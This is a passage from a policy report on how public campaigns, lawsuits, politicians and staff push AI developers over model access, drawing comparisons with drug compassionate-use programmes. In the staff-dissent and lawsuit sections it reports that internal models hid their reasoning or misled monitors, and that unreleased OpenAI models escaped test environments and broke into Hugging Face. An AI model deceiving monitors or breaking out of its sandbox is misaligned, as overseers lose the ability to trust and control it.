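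The share price findings are even harder to apply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when users campaigned for GPT-4o or when Anthropic launched Fable. Anthropic has since gone public, and its shares fell below their initial price for the first time in early trading on 24 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Axios published a story about staff fears at the company the same morning, but nobody has shown that the story caused the fall. King judged each fall against the company's previous 239 trading days, and Anthropic had been listed for far fewer. AI developers are also constantly in the news, so investors may learn little from one more protest.

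### Rivals and professional bodies

A developer that refuses access may permanently lose customers to a rival that grants it. How soon this happens depends on whether the rival already has a substitute. OpenAI already had a substitute when the European Union wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos, and Anthropic offered ENISA access within days of the EU's direct request. Other groups needed about six months to train good copies of GPT-2.

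Rivals can also weaken the developer's reason for refusing access. If people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere, withholding it does less to prevent harm, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks take other companies' models into account. Rival models don't help people who want one particular model, such as GPT-4o's most attached users.

Professional bodies can withhold approval or labour. Withholding approval works faster when the rules already exist, as *Nature*'s did, because critics only have to point to them. Withholding labour takes longer because enough members have to refuse and keep refusing. A small boycott by experts can succeed if the company can't replace them, but the Association for Human Mathematics has not left OpenAI without replacements.

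### Politicians' attention

Developers have to worry that politicians will investigate them, pass laws or restrict their products. Legislators are usually slow, and Meta released Llama 2 a month after US senators questioned it about LLaMA. Officials who can use their powers immediately are much faster. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order ended everyone's access to Fable the same day.

Politicians can react to news within hours without changing anything. After the Axios story in November, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, as IBTimes UK reported. Such statements may lead to hearings or a bill, but a developer can safely wait to see whether they do.

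### Staff who doubt that models are safe to release

Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and a developer's best researchers are hard to replace. The developer therefore has to worry that they will resign, talk to journalists or refuse to do the work. Employees can also object to managers before a launch, when the plan is still easy to change, although outsiders may never learn that anyone objected.

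The Axios story *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Staff also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

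This is serious evidence of dissent, but it does not show how common dissent is. The sources were anonymous, some of those describing the debates worked outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a small fraction of either workforce. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use.

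OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company said it had done these things because staff objected. The employees may have had some influence, but managers saw the same test results and could have reached the same conclusion.

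Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't solve the problem of controlling the model itself, as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out. For example, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An internal-only policy would also make it harder for mathematicians to get the models they want, unless the companies offered limited products for mathematics and science, one of the options Mills describes. Staff don't always press for restriction, either. Andrej Karpathy, for example, publicly criticized Fable's safeguards.

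### Lawsuits over the pace of development

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They want a court order that would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

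The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits cite Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance AI development could lead to disaster. Suing all five companies together is sensible, because a developer that stopped alone would fall behind the other four. But an order would not bind developers abroad, and its effect on access is unclear. If "current" includes models that only staff can use, OpenAI might still be free to release the model behind its October proofs.

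On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and that, according to the suit, the heads of the other three companies confirmed their agreement that day. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

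The subscribers accept that AI development needs to slow for safety but object to the companies agreeing on this privately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The subscribers say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", while the nonprofits deny that any industry has a right to regulate such products itself. The subscribers want value for money and the nonprofits want a freeze, but both object to letting the companies set the pace. If both won, the developers would have to stop where they are and could not arrange their own slowdown.

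Courts usually take too long to affect a particular release. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had another reason to stop training. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

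### What the polls add

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share in February, when 63% chose "too quickly", 2% chose "too slowly" and 16% were unsure, so the result was not a reaction to a single month's events.

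None of these questions were about who should be able to use a restricted model. Someone could think AI is developing too fast and still want GPT-4o back, since its users were protesting against the newer model that had replaced it. Another person might want slower development but equal access to existing models. Developers therefore can't treat the polls as evidence that the public opposes every request for access.

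Public opinion also puts little direct pressure on a company while people keep using its products. It is more likely to influence companies through elections, and even then slowly. In the autumn poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but he continued to oppose a slowdown.

### The campaigns compared

The last column rates the evidence that pressure caused the result, whatever the size of that result.

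| Demand | Lever | Who held the decision | Result | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all of GPT-2, 2019 | Criticism and replicas | OpenAI | Full release after nine months | Moderate for replicas, weak for criticism |
| Skip the GPT-3 waitlist, 2020–21 | Emails and posts to staff | OpenAI | Quick access for some applicants | Weak |
| Limit LLaMA, 2023 | Senators' questions | Meta | Meta released Llama 2 anyway | No concession |
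| Publish AlphaFold 3's code, 2024 | Open letter and a journal's rules | Google DeepMind | Promise within eight days, academic release within six months | Strong |
| Restore GPT-4o, August 2025 | Complaints and cancellations | OpenAI | Restored for subscribers | Very strong |
| Keep GPT-4o, February 2026 | Petition and threatened cancellations | OpenAI | Retired on schedule | No concession |
| Stop the expansion of Mythos access, 2026 | White House objections | Anthropic | Perhaps some weeks' delay, then a larger expansion | Weak |
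| Give the EU access to Mythos, 2026 | Regulators' request and a rival's offer | Anthropic | Offer to ENISA, with testing confirmed in September | Moderate |
| Open Mythos to the public, 2026 | Scattered complaints | Anthropic | Fable, with hacking blocked | Weak |
| Remove Fable's hidden limit, 2026 | Experts' criticism | Anthropic | Limit made visible but kept | Very strong |
| Return Fable after the US order, 2026 | Petition, open letter and lawsuit | US government | Returned with stricter safeguards | Weak |
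| Limit GPT-5.6 at launch, 2026 | Government request | OpenAI | Limited preview for 13 days | Very strong |
| Give mathematicians unreleased models, 2026 | Public statements and a boycott | OpenAI | No access, but more disclosure and some funding | Weak to moderate for the disclosure |

Developers made their clearest concessions to the public quickly, and kept what mattered most to them. DeepMind still protected its drug business, Anthropic limited help with AI research, and OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default. None of the concessions gave the public a dangerous ability that the developer had withheld.

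Pressure is also easier to identify as the cause when a company reverses itself overnight than when it changes course over nine months, because there are fewer other explanations. Slow or private pressure, especially from staff, may therefore have mattered more than the table suggests.

The number of supporters predicts very little about whether a company will give in. DeepMind gave in when just over 500 scientists had signed a letter, whereas OpenAI ignored a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. This fits King's finding about petitions. But the second GPT-4o campaign also got plenty of press coverage and failed, so coverage isn't enough when few customers use the product and the company has legal reasons to withdraw it.

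Governments can change a company's decision without a public campaign, though they don't always succeed. Their clearest success was the request to limit GPT-5.6, which came two weeks after the order against Fable, when the threat behind the request was easiest to believe.

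## Should a publicised plea earn one person access?

A publicised plea can be a good reason for a developer to look at someone's case again, but publicity alone is a poor reason to give that person a restricted model. There appears to be no documented case of a developer giving a withheld model to a named individual after a public campaign. The closest record comes from medicine, where patients have asked drug companies for unapproved drugs for decades, sometimes in public.

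In AI, the closest cases to a publicised plea earning one person access are the start-ups that got GPT-3 early by writing to OpenAI's staff. They were already on a waiting list, so writing mostly just saved them time. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, every paying subscriber got it. A developer may also have quietly given a model to someone who complained, and neither side would have had much reason to announce it.

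### Patients who already use AI

Sid Sijbrandij, who co-founded the software company GitLab, learned in November 2022 that he had cancer. When he had no standard treatments left, he and a small team gathered frequent scans, monthly blood tests and genetic data from the tumour. They used ChatGPT to put the results into one format, look for patterns and find relevant research. Experts reviewed its output. After targeted radioactive treatment and surgery, Sijbrandij reported no evidence of disease.

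OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer* (2026) credits this process with saving his life. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and nobody can separate ChatGPT's contribution from that of the treatments and specialists. The article doesn't name a model version or mention special access. His case is therefore evidence of what a patient with money and expert help can do with a product sold to the public, not of a developer making an exception.

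Paul Conyngham, an Australian AI consultant, used ChatGPT, Google's AlphaFold and the chatbot Grok to help design a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog, Rosie. He said the cancer shrank by about 75%, and Sam Altman shared the story on X. But Rosie was also receiving an approved type of immunotherapy, which more likely explains the improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026). The case shows how a moving story can reach millions of people before anyone knows whether the treatment worked.

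Some patients would probably benefit from better models. OpenAI reports on a project on rare childhood diseases in which a model suggested possible genetic causes and experts reviewed them. Physicians then established diagnoses in 4.8% of cases that earlier expert reviews had not resolved. Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the team's records. This suggests that a patient who asks for a stronger model has a small chance of a large benefit. A developer also has to consider how much the restricted model would add to what the patient can already use.

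### Josh Hardy and Chimerix

Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old from Virginia, had had cancer since infancy. In early 2014 he caught an adenovirus infection after a bone marrow transplant. The virus usually causes mild illness, but it can kill people with weak immune systems. His doctors wanted to try brincidofovir, an experimental antiviral made by Chimerix, a company with about 55 employees and no other drug.

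Chimerix had earlier given brincidofovir to more than 400 critically ill people, some individually and others through a government-funded programme. After that programme ended in 2012, the company refused all requests for compassionate use, meaning treatment with an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. It refused Josh's request twice.

On 6 March his mother, Aimee Hardy, asked for help on Facebook. Richard Plotkin, a retired trial lawyer who ran a children's cancer charity, helped her get on national television. In On the Media's *Hype and Hope*, Plotkin said the campaign needed "a face", ideally a mother pleading for her child. He also decided to make Kenneth Moch, Chimerix's chief executive, the villain. His charity's posts got 1.1 million hits on Facebook within four or five days.

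Each patient would have cost the company about $50,000, but Moch had other reasons for refusing. He did not see how he could say yes to Josh and refuse anyone else with a life-threatening infection that the drug might treat. Many requests could delay the trials needed for approval, and future patients might die during the delay. Moch also believed that companies should not choose patients based on friendship, money, politics or social media.

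Chimerix and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, began talks on 10 March and announced an agreement the next day. Chimerix would start a new trial in which 20 patients would all get the drug, with Josh as the first, instead of making an exception for him. He began treatment on 12 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Drugmaker reverses course, offers treatment to stricken 7-year-old* (2014) reports that the company had previously said it would not change its mind, and that supporters were about to travel to its office to protest.

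The campaign almost certainly caused the change. Chimerix acknowledged that Josh's story had helped speed up its talks with the FDA, and the first dose came six days after the Facebook post. The solution was better than a private favour because it let in other patients and produced data the company could use. But Josh was first because of his campaign, and Chimerix had turned away other patients before him.

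Josh recovered from the infection and lived for another two and a half years. *Mourning the Passing of 10-Year-Old Josh Hardy* (Larson, 2016) reports that he died on 22 September 2016, aged 10. His recovery did not establish that the drug, brincidofovir, worked in general. Chimerix announced in December 2015 that a late-stage trial of it against a different virus had failed, and the FDA eventually approved it for smallpox (FDA, 2021).

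According to KFF Health News' *Young Boy's Struggle To Survive Sparked Push For Drugs For Terminally Ill*, critics posted executives' home addresses online during the campaign, and some executives received death threats. Chimerix replaced Moch within a month. Even Plotkin, who had portrayed Moch as the villain, called his dismissal outrageous. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist at New York University, told the outlet that most of the industry became terrified of being "the next Chimerix".

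### How often public campaigns work for patients

Josh's case is famous partly because it succeeded. Mackey and Schoenfeld's *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* (2016) identified 23 cases of American patients campaigning online for experimental drugs, apparently including Josh's. Twenty used petitions, which drew between 448 and 525,738 signatures. In several campaigns with more than 100,000 signatures, the patient reportedly still had not received the drug, and wide publicity did not appear to improve the chances of access.

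KFF Health News' *Dying Patients With Rare Diseases Struggle to Get Experimental Therapies* reports that seven of the 19 cancer patients in the study got early access to the drugs they had requested. None of three patients with rare diseases did, although one joined a clinical trial. The article also cites a survey of more than 200 physicians, in which nearly 90% of those who had applied for experimental cancer drugs said they had obtained them.

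These figures don't show that campaigning makes matters worse. Families often go public after a company has refused them, so their cases are probably harder than the average request. The researchers also may have missed many small campaigns, because they found them through search engines and petition sites, and they relied partly on what families reported. A fair test would compare patients with similar illnesses who had all been refused, only some of whom then campaigned, but nobody seems to have done this.

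The FDA rarely blocks access to unapproved drugs. It approved about 99% of the requests it received between 2009 and 2014. But a patient first needs the company's agreement, and courts have consistently found no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. Many American states, and later Congress, passed "right to try" laws that let some patients bypass the FDA. These laws do not require companies to supply the drugs, so they would not have helped Josh.

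### The Johnson & Johnson committee

In May 2015 the drug company Johnson & Johnson asked NYU's medical ethicists to help it answer requests for compassionate use. The ethicists set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC), whose ten members came from several countries and included doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. Its first task was to advise on daratumumab, a scarce experimental drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

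A request went through these steps:

1. The patient's doctor filled in a standard form.
2. Medical staff at Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business, excluded patients who faced unacceptable risks or could use an approved treatment or join a trial.
3. Committee staff removed the names of the patient and doctor, and the patient's country, race and gender.
4. Three members voted, normally in time for the committee to reply within five working days. In an emergency, the chair and deputy could respond within 24 hours.
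5. Janssen made the final decision.

Members first asked whether the drug was too risky for the patient, then whether it had some chance of helping, and then whether any benefit was likely to last. They considered age, sole responsibility for dependants and past participation in a trial only when the drug was scarce and patients were otherwise similar. They rejected a lottery because it would ignore how likely each patient was to benefit, and first come, first served because it would favour patients whose doctors knew about the drug early.

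The compassionate use committee hid its members' identities at first so that nobody could lobby them. Kearns, Bateman-House and colleagues explain in *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018) that pressure for special treatment can come from a company's own executives as well as from celebrities, politicians and social media. With patients' names removed, the people voting could not tell which patients had famous supporters.

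Johnson & Johnson's *What is the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC)?* gives the results of the first 19 months:

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Janssen received | 324 |
| Janssen excluded before review | 144 |
| The committee reviewed | 180 |
| The committee recommended | 163 |
| Janssen approved | 165 |

The committee therefore recommended about 91% of the requests it reviewed, and Janssen approved about half of all the requests it received. The two extra approvals probably came from cases where the committee voted no but said it would support the patient if Janssen could supply certain information, which Janssen then did. Janssen could overrule the committee but consistently followed its advice.

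Removing names could not make access fair to people who never applied. Most requests came from a fairly small number of doctors, and the form was in English. The committee also never learned whether the patients it recommended had benefited, because Janssen could not give it those data. Johnson & Johnson pays for the committee's staff and organisation, so the committee is less independent than a public body would be. Still, the arrangement spread within the company, which had four such committees advising it by 2018. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* describes a continuing role advising on early access. Whether AI developers should copy the arrangement depends on problems that drug companies do not have.

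### The duty to publish a policy

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 requires many drug companies to publish their compassionate use policies. In BioCentury's *Lessons from a compassionate use firestorm* (2024), Arthur Caplan, who chairs the NYU committee, discussed how the Hardy case led to both the committee and the disclosure requirement. Other patients had pushed for disclosure, and an earlier bill was named after Andrea Sloan, who died of ovarian cancer in 2014.

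Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the published policy must include:

- contact details
- the procedure for making a request
- the general criteria for judging requests
- how long the company expects to take to acknowledge a request
- a link to the record of any clinical trial entry that describes expanded access

The duty covers drugs for serious conditions and starts no later than the first mid-stage trial, or earlier for some drugs on a fast track to approval. A published policy does not guarantee anyone access, and the company can change it at any time. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, explains that a company may even refuse every request, but must state that publicly. Sloan's bill would also have made companies explain each refusal in writing, but Mackey and Schoenfeld point out that lawmakers dropped that requirement when they made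 the bill part of the larger act. An applicant may therefore know the general criteria but not which one they failed to meet.

Many companies did not comply. *Implementation of 21st Century Cures Act Expanded Access Policies Requirements* (2021) examined 423 companies with cancer-related drugs and found public policies at only 140. Just 44 companies, about 10% of the total, had policies containing everything the act describes. A later analysis by Clinical Trials Arena found that 51% of the companies it checked appeared to comply fully. It covered a wider range of drugs and used a different method, so comparing the two figures may overstate how much compliance improved. The outlet also reports that the FDA does not widely enforce the rule.

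Small companies were the least likely to comply, and they are the ones a sudden campaign can overwhelm. If Chimerix had published its policy of refusing access, Josh still would not have got the drug, but his family and doctors would have known about the refusal sooner, and the company could have shown critics that it had not singled him out.

### Scott Adams's appeal to President Trump

In 2025 Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*, had advanced prostate cancer and was waiting for an infusion of the drug Pluvicto. He wrote on X that Kaiser of Northern California, his health insurer and care provider, had failed to schedule it, and that he would ask President Trump for help. Trump replied "On it!" on his social network. The next day Adams said he had an appointment for the following day, according to Michigan Public's *Dilbert creator taps Trump to get cancer drug* (2025).

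This case differs from Josh's, though people sometimes mention them together, because the FDA had approved Pluvicto three years earlier and Kaiser had treated more than 150 patients with it in Northern California. Adams wanted an appointment rather than an exception to a safety rule. He said he had waited months for the drug like everyone else, and thought Kaiser might have misplaced his files. The AI equivalent would be a security researcher who meets all the criteria but loses access because of a faulty identity check.

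Fixing such a mistake harms nobody, as long as the company doesn't make other patients wait longer. But Adams got a president's attention within a day because he was famous and knew people close to him. Anthony Wright, who runs the health care charity Families USA, was glad that Adams got help but said patients should not need a president to intervene. Kaiser did not say whether Trump's involvement had sped up the appointment. The timing makes it likely, though an ordinary complaint might have worked too.

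### The case for an exception

Urgency is the simplest argument for granting a plea. A dying patient may be unable to wait even a few months for a developer to build better safeguards or rewrite its criteria. *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* (Raus, 2016) cites research suggesting that new drugs take more than seven years on average to go from first human tests to approval. AI models usually reach the public much sooner, but Anthropic and OpenAI may still block the biology work that a patient wants to do.

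The duty to rescue strengthens the argument. Under this duty, someone who can save another person from serious harm with little sacrifice ought to do so. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if they cannot help children in danger elsewhere. Giving a patient an account would probably cost a developer far less than the $50,000 Chimerix expected to spend, so refusing because of cost or paperwork would be hard to defend.

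But the duty to rescue is weaker when the attempt is unlikely to work or endangers other people. It also does not depend on fame, so a developer that owes access to a patient on television owes the same to an unknown patient with the same disease, prospects and ability to use the model safely.

A campaign can also show that a rule is wrong. A developer may have written its biology policy with universities and drug companies in mind and never considered a patient working with a doctor. The plea then gives the developer information it lacked. This is the best argument for paying attention to publicity, but it supports changing the rule for everyone in that position rather than making one exception. Chimerix did something close to this when it opened a trial for 20 people.

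Some advocates of compassionate use appeal instead to autonomy, patients' right to decide which risks to take. Raus doubts that autonomy is enough to justify the existing drug programmes. The argument is less convincing still for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because patients cannot consent to a risk on behalf of strangers.

### The case against an exception

Publicity favours people who already have advantages. Josh's family had a trial lawyer with contacts in television. Bateman-House worried that minorities, immigrants and people not fluent in English would find it harder to run such a campaign. A child also attracts more sympathy than a middle-aged patient with an embarrassing illness. As an example of how social connections affect access, NYU Langone Health cites an Ebola epidemic in which American and European relief workers received a scarce experimental treatment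 before West Africans did.

Money can earn access in the same way. Raus describes an American millionaire with cancer who gave considerable funding to a trial at Uppsala University in Sweden in return for a place in it. He also avoided the random allocation that might have put him in the group without the drug. One could defend this because his money helped pay for a trial that other patients joined. A publicised plea usually brings others no such benefit.

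Granting one request also encourages others. Melissa Hogan, who consults on trials for rare diseases, told KFF Health News that patients in these small communities talk to each other, so a company knows that if one gets a drug, others will ask. Some companies therefore refuse everybody until a drug is close to approval. An AI developer that gives in to publicity has a worse problem, because applicants learn that a public campaign works better than an application form. Some of them will be dishonest, and a story about a sick relative is much easier to fabricate than evidence of a biosafety department.

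The objection about setting a precedent is weaker when the developer can state why it said yes. If it grants access because a named doctor will supervise the work and the patient needs one narrow ability, other patients can claim the same access only if they meet the same conditions. The objection is strongest when the developer really said yes because of the headlines, since it can't admit that and has no principle for turning down the next person.

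The most serious objection to giving one person access to a restricted AI model is that it could harm others. In medicine, companies fear that a death during compassionate use will delay a drug's approval and so hurt future patients, but KFF Health News reports that early access very rarely disrupts approval. Moch's fear was reasonable for a tiny company with one drug, though the usual risk is probably smaller than he feared. Individual access to restricted models has no comparable record, so a developer has to estimate the danger with much less evidence.

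A developer can test its own motives by asking whether it would approve the same application from someone nobody had heard of. If it would, the applicant should get access, and the campaign has merely corrected a delay or an oversight. Otherwise, the developer would be granting access because of the publicity rather than the facts of the case.

### The identifiable victim effect

What psychologists call the identifiable victim effect may explain why a single plea can outweigh a risk to many unknown people. People tend to give more help to one specific person than to a larger group described by numbers. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people give a charity up to $5 that they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Those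 who read both gave $1.43.

Later research found a much smaller effect or none. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated parts of the 2007 research with about 1,000 people and found no effect. It also reanalysed the earlier studies and found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

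The replication used imaginary donations, so it does not settle what people do when they give real money. But the effect is clearly less reliable than its fame suggests, and a sympathetic applicant will not necessarily overwhelm a developer's judgement.

These experiments also tested donors rather than executives facing public criticism. Bateman-House thought some drug companies were moved by Josh's plight and others by fear of bad publicity. An executive who feels no special sympathy for an applicant may still give in to avoid national condemnation. The failed replication therefore weakens one explanation of why pleas work, but it doesn't show that pleas are ineffective.

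### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how publicity can lead a company to the wrong decision. Suppose that giving one applicant a restricted model would bring that person a benefit worth $50,000. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious misuse, by the applicant or by someone who steals the account, and such misuse would cause $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage:

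$1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $100,000

The expected loss is twice the benefit, so the company should refuse. Access would be worth granting only if the chance of misuse were below 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the applicant has a large following, and refusing would cost the company $200,000 in bad publicity. Even if the company had to pay for all the damage from misuse, it would expect to save $100,000 by granting access. The victims would probably bear much of that damage, so the company would have even more reason to agree. But the publicity has not made the model any safer or more useful. Customers who leave in anger mostly take their money to a rival, so society as a whole loses less than the company does.

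Vetting changes the result in a way that publicity does not. Suppose that checking the applicant's identity, purpose and computer security cuts the chance of misuse tenfold:

| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the applicant | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of serious misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Net result for everyone together | −$50,000 | +$40,000 |
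| Chance of at least one misuse in 1,000 such grants | 9.5% | 1.0% |

If the company vets the applicant, granting access has a net benefit across everyone affected, as long as the checks cost less than $40,000. The company can then approve an unknown applicant as well as a famous one.

The last row of the table shows why precedent matters. If one grant with a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious misuse leads to 1,000 similar grants, the chance of at least one case of serious misuse among them is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1000). The expected damage from the 1,000 grants would be $100 million, against benefits of $50 million.

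This calculation treats each grant as a separate risk, which may be too optimistic. If one criminal finds a way to fool the identity check, others can copy it. Once word spreads that dramatic pleas win access, the people who make the most dramatic ones may also be riskier than ordinary applicants.

The benefit is just as uncertain, and it could be much larger than $50,000. If saving a life is worth $10 million, then $50,000 is the value of raising a patient's chance of survival by half a percentage point. With the other numbers used here, an improvement of more than one point would justify access even without vetting. So a developer should not dismiss a dying patient's request simply because the model is dangerous. The developer needs a doctor's or scientist's opinion of what the model could do for that patient, which a petition cannot provide.

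### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An experimental drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it. The patient can learn about and accept the risks, and a doctor can judge whether they are worth taking. A model with strong abilities in biology or hacking can endanger other people, who have not agreed to the risk. A patient's medical need is therefore a weaker reason to grant access to a model than to a drug, because it has no bearing on whether someone else might misuse the account.

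Doctors can confirm an illness with scans and blood tests, while a developer can only make an informed guess about someone's intentions. NYU's committee could safely remove names from its requests because it was judging who would benefit from the drug. But a developer needs to know who the applicant is, at least when it checks for misuse.

In other ways, access to a model is easier to grant than access to a drug. A developer can monitor a hosted model and withdraw access, whereas a patient can't return a pill after swallowing it. Supply is also less of a problem, since another user takes up some computing capacity but doesn't deplete a limited stock. The developer can also lift only the blocks that interfere with the patient's work, and only for a few weeks.

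The developer may withdraw access too late, since a single dangerous answer might be enough for someone planning an attack. Monitoring may also require honest patients to let a company store their genetic data and medical history. A patient might reasonably accept this for a chance of treatment, but the developer should explain it before the patient applies.

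## What safeguards can developers adopt against pressure?

Developers can limit the influence of publicity by setting rules before anyone requests access, choosing carefully who applies those rules, and letting outsiders check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this when they decide whether to release a model. Most safeguards for decisions about individual applicants are still proposals.

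| Safeguard | Pressure it should reduce | Status at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for applicants | Fame and connections | In use |
| Release conditions fixed before launch | Customers, investors and rivals | In use, but companies can rewrite them |
| Minimum notice before retirement | Protests at sudden losses | Notice is common, but its length varies |
| Reviewers separate from sales and publicity staff | Lost income and bad headlines | Proposal |
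| Outside committee for applications | The company's own interests | Proposal |
| Requests judged without names | Fame and sympathy | Proposal |
| Lottery among equally qualified applicants | Connections and persistence | Proposal |
| Board approval | Managers' commercial aims | In use for some decisions |
| Evaluators with inside access | Misleading claims by the company | In use since October 2026 |
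| Limited forms of access | All-or-nothing demands | Partly in use |
| Written reasons and appeals | The need to go public | Partly in use |
| Public counts | Hidden favours | In use for account bans, a proposal for access requests |

None of them protects a developer from a government order like the one that shut down Fable in June 2026.

### Rules set beforehand

Published criteria make favours riskier, because rejected applicants can ask why someone with weaker qualifications got in. They do little good if the company makes unexplained exceptions or has no programme for the kind of access people want. Safety researchers had no such programme in summer 2026. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one participant listed programmes that loosen cybersecurity safeguards but could not recall any that loosened the limits on AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for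 dangerous abilities, had said publicly that, for a pre-release test, OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not have a version of Fable without its limits on AI research. Another participant recalled that outside researchers could once get an early version of GPT-4 by sending a Slack message, which favoured people who knew whom to message.

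Release conditions are supposed to stop managers from lowering their standards when a rival launches something or customers become impatient. OpenAI set its Critical threshold for hacking before it built Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that threshold, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI still judged for itself whether those safeguards were good enough, which is the usual weakness of such conditions.

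Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, although Anthropic made the comparison itself. The company keeps the goal's original wording online so that readers can see whether the target changed.

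A minimum notice period gives users time to move their work and the company time to hear objections before it switches a model off. OpenAI's notice for ChatGPT models has ranged from none to 90 days, so users cannot plan around it. OpenAI could promise 90 days for every model, with an exception for urgent safety problems. The promise would also have to cover changes to what users get from a model the company still offers, as when OpenAI rerouted GPT-4o conversations.

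### When companies rewrite their own rules

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was getting close. Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped the promise, but people had to look hard to find this. The change log in its current policy lists the change under March 2025, with the explanation that keeping the promise would have added unnecessary complexity.

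Another revision, on 14 May 2025, is more troubling because of its timing. Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first put ASL-3 protections into effect. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but a rule can't do much to restrain a company that relaxes it just before having to comply.

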